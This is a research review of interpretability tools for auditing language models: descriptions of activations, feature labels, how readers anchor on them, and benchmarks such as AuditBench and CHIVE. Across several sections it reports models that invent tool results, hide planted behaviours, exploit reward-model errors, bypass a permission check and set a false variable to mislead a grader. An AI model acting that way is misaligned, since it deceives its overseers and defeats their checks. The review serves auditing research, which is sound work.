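The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. They also mentioned deception and something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Because the descriptions of earlier tokens mentioned neither, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was noticing a discrepancy and had not been planning to deceive.

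They then checked the account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. When answering, the model drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own.

This check supports the account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't test the interpretation of "deception". A planned deception could have gone unmentioned at the earlier tokens, as the suspicion did in the blackmail test. The mention of deception may also be wrong, since it appeared at only one token and the verbalizer can infer things that aren't in the activation. The word "incorrect" is ambiguous too, because the tool's answer was in fact wrong. An audit report could state with some confidence that the model trusted its own arithmetic, but should leave open whether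 the model meant to mislead the user.

Researchers can test some claims about a model's plans by experiment. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, which is good evidence that the description reflected something the model was using.

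*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports the closest test for dishonesty. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, office tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. They took 48 descriptions from each case and counted how many contained hints such as "mock license records". When the model hadn't invented anything, only about 1% of descriptions contained such hints. The researchers can't confirm that the model knew it was making up the results.

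### Laying out descriptions for a reader

These findings suggest showing several descriptions together, with their claims counted and checked. Here is an invented display for the assistant that reported passing tests:

| Claim | In 5 descriptions of this token | In the 10 latest tokens | Check against the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is a report on software tests | 5 | 10 | True |
| The software handles payments | 1 | 1 | False: it is a calendar |
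| The assistant never ran the tests | 2 | 3 | True |
| The assistant knows this | 2 | 1 | Can't be checked |

The last two rows could easily come from one sentence in a description. Separating them helps keep readers from treating evidence that the tests never ran as support for the claim about what the assistant knows.

Showing several samples lets readers see where the descriptions disagree. When the samples give three different real names for Jonn Hart, it is obvious that the NLA doesn't have the right one. If a website used a language model to tidy the samples into one coherent paragraph, readers would lose this warning.

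Agreement between descriptions is harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested repetition across neighbouring tokens, so their result may not apply to repeated descriptions of the same token, which could all share one error. Descriptions can also agree because they are vague. *Self-explaining SAE features* (Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method in which researchers insert a feature into a model's prompt and ask the model what the feature means. The explanations contradicted one another when the researchers inserted the feature too weakly, and became generic enough to fit almost anything when they inserted it too strongly.

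The counts aren't probabilities, so a baseline would help, as in "10 of 48 descriptions mention invented data, compared with about 1 in 100 for honest transcripts".

The display should mark false claims rather than delete them. If it deleted them, readers would see only the true claims and the uncheckable ones, and could not tell how often the NLA is wrong. Training can cause a similar problem. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accurate claims and penalised false ones, which made the checkable claims more accurate. But claims about the model's inner state were neither rewarded nor penalised, so an NLA with few visible errors after this training may be no more reliable about what the model believes.

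Rewarding accuracy throughout training also made the text vague. Given a notice about a Korean language event that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the retrained one described a "likely university setting". Bazzani and Mossing therefore used the reward only briefly, at the end of training.

The display should also show which tokens it covers. An NLA generates roughly 500 tokens for each activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Generating five descriptions per token would lower that limit to about 2,000.

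None of these choices is supported by evidence from readers, because language models or the researchers themselves judged the descriptions in these studies. This is a concern because longer explanations made people more confident in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. An NLA's descriptions are much longer than those explanations, and they are worded in terms of the thoughts and intentions an auditor is already looking for.

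## Choosing the order of evidence and the checks readers make

Suppose a feature is labelled "references to coffee", but its examples include "coffin". An overseer who reads the label first may take "coffin" for a stray error, while one who reads the examples first has a better chance of noticing the letters "coff". Psychologists call this influence of a first interpretation on later judgements anchoring. Designers of displays therefore have to choose the order of the evidence as well as the evidence itself.

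*First Impressions* (2026) tested a closely parallel case, in which people read an AI summary and a set of user reviews in one order or the other, then rated their attitude and how likely they were to buy. The summary influenced their ratings more when they read it first, while the user reviews had about the same influence in either position. If labels work like the summary and examples work like the reviews, showing the examples first would reduce the label's influence without reducing that of the examples.

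People's numerical estimates also end up closer to a suggested number when they see it first. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw a suggested number either before or after some background information. Their estimates ended up about 51% of the way from the suggested number to the true value when they saw the number first, and 68% of the way when they saw it afterwards. According to *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people also anchor more on AI suggestions when they have little time, as someone with forty features to check normally does.

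More evidence doesn't reliably undo a first misreading. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), one participant wrongly ranked inputs by importance using a chart that showed how a prediction changes with an input. A second explanation seemed to agree, so the participant took it as confirmation, although the two explanations supported different kinds of conclusion. Another participant couldn't make sense of the second explanation and ignored it. Readers could likewise take a score beside a wrong label as confirmation of the label, or ignore the score.

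### Three experts and 16,384 features

The only direct evidence about reading order for model features comes from DECODE, which Kim and colleagues built to find badly described features and work out what went wrong. They used all 16,384 features of one dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the system showed twenty examples from four levels of firing strength, descriptions from three explainers, and detection, fuzzing and embedding scores for each description.

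The system also split the descriptions into phrases and grouped phrases with similar meanings. If group $k$ contains phrases from $E_k$ of the three explainers, and $w_k$ is the total weight of its phrases (each explainer's phrases share a weight of 1), the agreement score is

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_k \frac{E_k - 1}{2}\, w_k$$

A phrase that only one explainer wrote adds nothing, and $S$ reaches 1 when every phrase belongs to a group containing all three.

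Three interpretability researchers, with one to three years of experience, gave features one of five diagnoses. Each made 138 to 168 judgements by hand in about two hours, and a classifier trained on those judgements labelled the rest. The totals in the last column therefore come mostly from the classifier.

| Diagnosis | What it means | Features per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The descriptions match the pattern in the examples | 7,319 to 8,403 |
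| Missed syntax | The descriptions leave out a shared spelling or part of a word | 70 to 1,187 |
| Missed context | The descriptions leave out a shared topic, field or tone | 243 to 731 |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 to 7,613 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | 18 to 57 |

The page on which the experts judged descriptions showed the examples first, then the grouped descriptions, then the scores. One expert read the descriptions first instead. For one feature, this expert saw the word "missing" in the descriptions, found few matches for it in the examples and marked the descriptions as inadequate. The expert later noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the diagnosis to "well explained". The same thing happened with two more features. The two experts who first formed their own idea from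 the examples made no such reversals.

Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring and recommend making readers look at the evidence first. But it isn't clear which judgement was anchored. The expert may have first looked too literally for the word "missing", in which case reading the description first led to too little trust in it. Or the expert may have stretched "citation omitted" to fit a phrase already in mind. The difference could also be one of temperament, since there was one person on one side and two on the other, and nobody was randomly assigned to an order. The case does show that putting the examples at the top of a page doesn't guarantee people read them first.

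Descriptions can still help a reader who looks at the examples first. Another expert could find no pattern in a feature's examples, so they took "careful examination of records" from the descriptions as a guess to test. They went back to the examples and found several that didn't fit.

The scores changed almost none of the experts' decisions. One expert ignored them, another said they had little influence, and the third consulted them but always kept the original judgement, even after a low score prompted another look at the examples.

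There was some reason to ignore the scores. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' results with labels assigned from automatic measures alone, using 233 features that at least one expert had diagnosed by hand. The table shows the share of each kind of feature they recognised.

| Kind of feature | Scores alone | Individual experts |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy activation | 10% | 67% to 87% |
| Well explained | 84% | 55% to 75% |
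| Incoherent splitting | 77% | 23% to 44% |

An auditor who relied on scores alone would have accepted 58% of the noisy features, whose examples have nothing in common, as well explained. The experts made the opposite mistake more often, rejecting many features that deserved to pass. Part of the difference comes from the cutoff, an average score of 0.35, which the researchers had chosen for screening features before human review. A stricter cutoff would have let through fewer noisy features but rejected more good ones.

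Taking all five diagnoses together, the gap nearly disappears. The overall measure was macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over the five diagnoses:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c=1}^{5} \frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}$$

Here $R_c$ is the share of features with diagnosis $c$ that the method recognised, and $P_c$ is the share of its diagnoses of $c$ that were correct. Scores alone reached 0.36, single experts 0.37 to 0.41, and the three experts combined 0.62. Each type of diagnosis counts equally, so two-fifths of the result depends on the 27 features with missed syntax or missed context.

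The low figures for single experts reflect the classifier's performance more than the experts' own. The diagnoses the experts made by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's extensions of their work scored 0.23 to 0.29. The 233 features were also harder than average, because the system steers people towards ambiguous cases.

The study scored the experts against the opinion of one of the paper's authors, who labelled the features with help from Claude Opus 4.8 and without seeing the experts' answers. It had no control group using an ordinary feature page, and nobody stated a probability, so it can't show whether DECODE improved anyone's calibration.

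Comparing two features side by side also revealed a fault that neither page would show alone. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and seemed to cover all of them except "state". Another fired only on "state". The descriptions were accurate, but someone using the first feature to find words beginning with "sta" would miss one of the most common. A "deception" feature could have a similar gap where a neighbouring feature fires instead, so an auditor should check the neighbours before treating the feature's not firing as evidence that deception is absent.

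### Making people commit before they see advice

One way to enforce an order is to hide the label until the reader has written something down. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance so that people think a problem through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that doctors must consider a second hypothesis before accepting a diagnosis. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes a system that shows ophthalmologists the AI's findings only after they have submitted their own.

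In the standard experiment on AI advice, from *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, with or without a statement of its confidence. Others had to decide first and could then revise, had to click to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

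| When the AI named the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people with no AI still did much better on these questions. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no evidence that committing to an answer works better than waiting half a minute.

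Lower accuracy on questions with correct advice largely offset this benefit. Over all questions, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since the advice was wrong on a quarter of the questions, accuracy on the rest must have fallen from roughly 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing lowers reliance on correct advice. Even so, the gap between how often people followed good advice and bad advice widened from about 8 points to about 19, so forcing made people better at telling the two apart as well as more suspicious of advice in general.

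Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with the help of AI recommendations. Three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, notes that forcing can worsen automation bias in some settings. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, a checklist improved medical students' diagnoses of written cases, but a separate course in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors.

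### When the first guess is wrong

Readers who commit to their own idea before seeing the label may anchor on that idea instead. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, their evidence and their confidence before seeing a language model's answer. It notes that nobody knows whether this reduces harmful reliance or entrenches a wrong first estimate. Entrenchment is a reasonable concern, because *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations more when these matched their own judgement.

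*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening in quiz tournaments. Nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, worked with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on a guess, saw two AIs' answers with each AI's confidence and explanation, and then gave a final answer. The first guess was right 42.8% of the time and the final answer 81.7%. Choosing one of the two AIs at random would have been right 59.4% of the time, so the teams used the advice well.

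Overall, teams missed only 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct answer, but they missed 64.5% when one AI agreed with their wrong guess. A reader of features can make the same mistake. Someone who has written "characters who lie" after looking at ten stories, and then finds that phrase in one of three descriptions, may stop reading the other two.

Specific evidence seemed to help people change their minds. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited particular clues from the question. For a feature, the equivalent would be a description that cites its evidence, such as "fires on the letters 'coff', as in examples 3 and 11", which the reader can check in seconds.

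The 12% is only a correlation. The AIs that cited clues may have been better in other ways, or the questions may have been easier. Players were also drawn to explanations containing quotations, but the best signs of a correct answer were that its explanation showed an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning. Citing evidence was one of the few qualities that predicted both trust and correctness. Citations are therefore worth showing, but readers have to read the cited passage itself. The study also can't show that committing first helped, because every team did it.

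### Warnings about a system's limits

A simpler safeguard is to tell people at the start that the labels may be wrong, but the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues suggests this may not help much. Its strongest introduction showed people that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could change the AI's prediction a great deal. But people who saw it trusted the individual predictions slightly more than those given the least information (0.73 against 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1).

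Whether that counts as better calibration depended on the measure of the AI's quality. The researchers compared trust with six such measures, and the two groups differed significantly on three. It made no difference whether people saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions. On average, the set of cases people happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's quality, and adding the introduction explained only about 3% more.

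People's calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases, but only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so participants had no direct way to learn which predictions were wrong. Overseers reading feature labels usually have no direct way to learn which labels are wrong either. A general warning on a website's front page will probably help them less than a chance to catch a particular wrong label, which requires a test whose answer they can see.

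### One feature, step by step

These findings suggest an order of steps for inspecting an important feature. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and the evidence for individual steps comes mostly from other tasks.

1. **Examples.** Read a sample that includes weak firings and near misses, with everything else hidden.
2. **Own hypothesis.** Write one sentence saying when the feature fires, and a probability that it is right. "No pattern" is an acceptable answer.
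3. **Alternatives.** Open the other descriptions and look for examples that each one fails to explain, starting with the description closest to your own.
4. **Label.** Read the official label and note whether it claims more than the examples support. Then state a new probability.
5. **Score.** Use a low score as a reason to look again, and don't let a high one settle the matter.
6. **Own text.** Write new passages, predict whether the feature will fire on each, and run the model.

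Recording the probabilities keeps readers from forgetting how unsure they were. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) recommends similar steps for people who label news articles with an AI, including showing them their original confidence and letting them revise it before and after they read the AI's explanation. A large jump in probability at step 4 with no new example to support it is a sign that the label itself persuaded the reader.

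Only the last step can surprise readers with a result nobody selected in advance. One of the DECODE experts asked for this step, wanting to type in text and see whether a feature fired. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that offers this. One user examined a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics" and found that it fired strongly on "plant" meaning a factory. The user then typed in new sentences containing the word and confirmed that the feature responded mainly to the word itself. Another user found that a feature that fired on superheroes also fired on Harry Potter, but not on Hercules. The 12 test users rated this part of the system 4.42 out of 5 for checking what a feature means, but the study didn't measure whether their conclusions were right.

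A few passages can settle a lot when two hypotheses make very different predictions. Take the invented "deception" feature, and suppose that after step 5 an auditor is 60% sure that it fires on assistants' false reports. The rival view is that it fires on stories and news about dishonesty, and that the few assistant passages among the examples fired for some other reason. The auditor writes five false reports, each with a log that contradicts it. If the first view is right, the feature should fire on about half of them, and if the rival is right, on about 5%. Suppose it fires on two. The odds in favour of the first view become

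$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\frac{0.5^2\times 0.5^3}{0.05^2\times 0.95^3} \approx 22$$

which is a probability of about 96%. If it had fired on none, the probability would have dropped to about 6%.

The auditor should also write five honest reports that differ only in the log. Otherwise, a feature that responds to software testing would pass just as easily. It helps to include passages that should activate the feature if the rival hypothesis is right, because people tend to write examples that suit their own idea. Even then, the model is only reading a false report that a person typed, so the test shows what kind of text the feature responds to, but not what happens when the model itself is being dishonest.

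### How long it takes, and when to add a second reader

The DECODE experts took 28 to 50 seconds to compare two features, 45 to 56 seconds to judge a feature's descriptions, and 50 to 65 seconds to say what was wrong with a bad one. They can't have read all twenty examples closely in that time, even though the system highlighted firing words and outlined repeated phrases. The author who made the reference labels took about two minutes per feature. Reading forty search results at a minute each takes forty minutes. Writing and running test passages takes longer still, so the full procedure suits only the few features that could affect a conclusion.

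Adding readers helped a great deal in DECODE, mostly because more people looked at more features. When the researchers combined the three experts' work, replacing the classifier's guesses with diagnoses made by hand added a net 158 correct labels. Taking a majority vote on the 33 features that two or three experts had examined added a net nine. An overseer with a long list and a second reader should therefore usually split the list with that reader, rather than have both examine every feature.

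That comparison understates the value of a second opinion, because the researchers counted unbroken ties as errors. In an audit, two readers who disagree can go back to the examples together or write a passage that would decide the question. The experts also disagreed in a fairly predictable way, mainly over how strict to be about calling a feature well explained when its examples were untidy. A shared set of worked cases might fix this. Kim and colleagues suggest keeping such a set and sending only borderline features to more than one person.

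Pooling judgements can work well when the features are clear. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used descriptions to predict whether features would fire on 30 passages, and their averaged answers were right for 27. But the researchers drew those features from the 60 with the highest scores, and the result doesn't show how much worse one expert would have done alone.

A rough rule is that a second reading is worth its cost when

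$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the first judgement is wrong, $d$ is the chance that a second reader would expose the error, $L$ is the time the error would waste and $c$ is the time the second reading takes. If $p$ is 30%, $d$ is 50% and the second reading takes ten minutes, the error has to cost more than about 67 minutes. Mislabelling one of forty search results rarely costs that much. Building a week's investigation on a "deception" feature that really tracks crime fiction costs far more, and so does dismissing one that was right. The second reader should start from the examples without seeing the first reader's hypothesis, since otherwise it becomes one more label at the top of the page.

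## Turning a reading of internals into an audit finding

An auditor who has read a feature's examples and tested it on new text may be fairly sure of when it fires. The auditor still has to decide whether the model has a hidden behaviour, what causes it, and how sure to be of both answers. In 2026, researchers tested this step with AI agents as the auditors, and evidence from internals helped less than one might expect.

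### Gaps in a feature display

A feature display can't reveal a hidden behaviour that the dictionary failed to capture. Large dictionaries also produce false alarms, so a feature found by searching needs a second test on text that wasn't used in the search. Suppose an auditor searches 262,144 features for any that are unusually active in the audited model, and one in 1,000 looks unusual by chance, giving about 262 false leads. If one feature does track a hidden behaviour, a flagged feature picked at random has less than a 0.4% chance of being the right one. Retesting the flagged features on new transcripts would leave about 0.3 false leads on average, if chance results in the two tests are independent.

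A feature's activation does not show what caused the behaviour, since a "deception" feature might respond to a false report only after the model has chosen the words.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another writes code that passes tests by hard-coding the answers.

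Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour in two ways, with documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to admit to it, because models that confess are too easy to audit. Without this step, models taught from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts. Some models learned only to imitate answers that revealed nothing, while others were also penalised for confessing.

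The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model. The researchers tested 13 tool configurations, which were chat alone and chat with each of 12 other tools. At the end of each audit, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any was right. With 16 audits per model, each overall success rate comes from 896 audits.

Audits using chat alone succeeded 35.5% of the time. Audits using the three best tools succeeded 51.6% to 58.0% of the time, and none of those tools used the model's internals. In each, a second AI wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once and returned the audited model's responses.

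Five tools were "white-box", meaning they read or changed the model's internals. They were SAE features, an activation oracle, the logit lens (which converts intermediate activations into predicted words) and two forms of steering (which adds a direction to the activations). Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average change with white-box tools |
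|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Imitation only | Less than 1 point (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | Confessions penalised | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Confessions penalised | −3.8 points |

The average change from chat alone across all four groups is close to zero. But one tool, which steered the model towards honesty, succeeded only 22.3% of the time, 13 points below chat alone. The other four tools must therefore have averaged about 3 points above chat alone. SAE features and the logit lens gave little benefit in any group.

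SAE features did help with some behaviours. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the features, some of which were about AI governance. With the activation oracle, it succeeded in 14 of 16.

Several tools produced accurate evidence when the researchers examined their output separately, but didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons:

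- **Agents often didn't use the tool.** In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.
- **Noisy output distracted them.** Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.
- **They couldn't turn evidence into the right hypothesis.** For the model that hard-coded test answers, the SAE display included a feature about input and output formats in programming contests. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

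The last problem is the most relevant to display design. The feature's label accurately described a topic, but the hidden behaviour was a habit. A display could help by showing a suggested test alongside the label, such as giving the model a programming problem that has no solution.

Even a successful audit here would make a poor report. At least one of the agent's ten guesses was right, but the agent didn't have to indicate which, and the researchers didn't measure its confidence.

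The success rates also show how little reassurance a clean audit gives. If the chance of a hidden behaviour is $p$ before the audit, and the audit would find such a behaviour with probability $q$, then afterwards

$$P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

If a model has a 50% chance of having a behaviour before the audit, and the audit never reports a behaviour that isn't there, a clean result from the best tool, which has a 58% success rate, lowers that chance to 30%. In the hardest group, where models learned from conversations and were penalised for confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, so a clean result lowers the chance only to 44%.

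### Predicting what an edit will do

Planted behaviours may be unlike those that arise in ordinary training. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether the same kinds of tool help to explain behaviours that nobody planted. Their method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collect 30 responses to each.
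2. Have another AI pick out unexpected behaviours.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt in various ways and measure how often the behaviour then occurs.
4. Have an AI judge check whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B wrongly described the output of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it.

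The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 points. The measured change was at least 50 points for true claims and at most 15 for false ones. The false claims were plausible because each came from a hypothesis the investigating agent had chosen to test.

A second AI, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some versions of the test, it could also examine Gemma's activations up to five times. With the SAE, it chose up to 32 tokens each time and saw the labels of the 15 most active features for each token. With an NLA, it saw free-text descriptions of the tokens it chose. With an activation oracle, it asked questions about part of the transcript.

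This setup meets several conditions for a fair comparison of formats, since it has known answers, plausible false claims and stated probabilities. The table gives results for 1,294 claims, including repeats with two other AIs as the reader. The accuracy figures are estimated from how often Opus was right and how often each tool changed its answers.

| Shown with the transcript | AUROC, Opus 4.8 | AUROC, GPT-5.5 | AUROC, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Accuracy, Opus 4.8 |
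|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 | About 73% |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 | About 73% |
| NLA descriptions | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 | About 72% |
| SAE labels | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 | About 72% |

No reader did better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA and the SAE. The result was the same for a second model, for a model that reasons before answering, and for 4,433 claims without the quality filters. The researchers also had another AI, Claude Fable 5, try overnight to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, and it found nothing that helped.

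The NLA's descriptions made Opus more likely to decide that an edit would have no effect, so it missed more of the real causes. This matters to an auditor, but it doesn't show in Opus's overall accuracy. With the NLA, Opus was right about 63% of the edits that changed the behaviour, down from 73%, and about 81% of those that didn't, up from 74%.

### Descriptions that leave out the cause

The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. They explicitly stated the cause for 3 of the 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour (0.6%). Reading every token of the transcript, instead of only those Opus chose, raised this to 1.2%.

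Weaker clues were more common. A judge found at least one in the NLA's output for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. On its own, such a clue would raise the probability that a claim is true from 50% to about 61%. But the clues mostly repeated what the transcript already showed, and adding them to the transcript-based predictions improved the AUROC by only 0.001.

Sometimes the descriptions were misleading. In one case, a user asked, without naming a channel, what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one. After reading them, Opus lowered its estimate from 56% to 32% that changing the default would matter, although the change eliminated the behaviour.

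In another case the NLA helped. Gemma had explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, when it was a by-product of decompiling software. Opus had to predict whether Gemma would give the same explanation if shown the snippet without the surrounding code. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned optimisation but never decompiling, which suggested a memorised association. Opus raised its probability from 25% to 72%, and Gemma did give the same explanation.

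Karvonen and colleagues don't conclude that the tools are useless. Their evaluation uses the effects of edits, which anyone who can run the model can test directly, as a proxy for harder questions that can't be tested this way. Most of the behaviours in the evaluation were also simple, such as coding mistakes. A model may represent what it is doing more distinctly when it writes code to fool a grader than when it makes a mistake. Auditors also often want to know what a model believed, which is a different question from whether an edit would change its answer.

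They argue that the tools are still valuable because they provide evidence about internal states that auditors can't get any other way. If so, auditors also have no direct way to check that evidence. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on a tool's output as only "suggestive evidence" until the tool outperforms the transcript on questions with known answers.

Another defence is that the tools are good for suggesting hypotheses, even if they can't confirm them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with four behaviours from the original NLA paper. They described each one, without its cause, to two older Claude models. Each model's first three guesses included the cause in at least six of ten attempts. For the tool that returned 492, both models' first guess was always that Claude had trusted its own arithmetic. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote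 the descriptions, so they may have included hints. Still, it makes sense to ask a language model for hypotheses before examining the internals.

### A hidden motive that an NLA helped to find

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with NLAs in an auditing game. The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It was trained on invented documents about a study of 52 such errors, including a preference for chocolate in recipes, and learned to exploit 47 of them and conceal the reason. To win, an AI agent had to show that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors.

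Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't help, because they had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model errors. The NLA helped agents connect the habits, but didn't significantly increase the number they found.

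This success depended on the choice of layer. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a relevant feature. Explanations from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific habits, but not reward models.

The NLA also started as a copy of the audited model, so it may have retained information about the invented documents. Its training text didn't include them, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training the NLA brought out knowledge already in the model. That was enough to win the game, but if the phrase "reward model bias" came from this retained information, it would show what the audited model had learned, not what it was representing when it added chocolate to a recipe.

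### Why the two results can differ

The important clue in the auditing game was a mention of reward models in an NLA's description of a recipe request. An auditor would notice it because reward models have no obvious connection to recipes. In CHIVE, the cause was the parameter names "max" and "min", which were already in the prompt and would stand out no more in a description than the rest of the code.

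*AuditBench* partly fits this explanation. White-box tools helped most with models that had learned from documents, as the model in the auditing game had, but only when the researchers hadn't penalised confessions.

The starting points also differed. Agents in the game almost never won without an NLA, so a useful clue had plenty of room to help, while Opus could already predict the effects of edits fairly well from transcripts. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because with the model that reasons before answering, the tools didn't help even on the claims that Opus was unsure about.

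Nobody knows which test is more like auditing a model whose hidden aim arose in ordinary training. Meanwhile, an auditor should follow up any content that has no apparent source in the transcript, and give little weight to descriptions that only repeat the transcript.

### From AI readers to people

The readers in all these tests were AI agents, but some of the findings should also apply to people because they concern what the tools produce. A person can't learn the cause from a description that doesn't state it either. A model steered towards honesty would also admit to faults it doesn't have when talking to a person.

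Other findings may not carry over to people. A person looking at a page of features can't forget to open the tool, although the DECODE experts mostly ignored the scores in front of them. A summary may help a person more than it helps Opus, because Opus can read a long transcript closely in seconds and a person may skim it. A fluent summary may also persuade a person more easily.

In a separate experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave those explanations to five AIs that were predicting the effects of edits. This helped the weakest AIs but misled the strongest, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. People could resemble either group, depending on how well they can read the transcript themselves.

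*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from people. Four teams of researchers investigated a model with the same kind of hidden objective, and three found it, using SAEs, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data. Because the teams combined methods, the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. An experiment like CHIVE with human readers would be more informative, especially if it included people who saw only the transcript.

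### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports tests the company ran before release, describes a case that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retell. The model was told not to use macros, but it used one anyway and set a variable in its script to indicate that it had used none. NLA descriptions of the model's internals suggested that it meant the variable to mislead a grader. Anyone reading the script can see that the variable is false, so the NLA descriptions add only the claim about the model's purpose.

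In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless actions, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware these were transgressive. The sentence includes no error rate for this claim about what the model knew.

Such claims often also imply a cause. Karvonen and colleagues cite an example from recent system cards, the claim that a model saw its bypassing of a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check if it had seen the bypass as illegitimate, which a reading of its activations doesn't show. Karvonen and colleagues also note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tools with reading the transcript alone, and suggest separating what the tools reveal from what the transcript reveals.

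Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) puts its analysis of internals in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment. Its summary bases the main conclusions about alignment on tests of behaviour and monitoring of real use. The reliability section seems a sensible place for evidence from internals, because such evidence can show that a test may be unreliable without establishing what the model intended.

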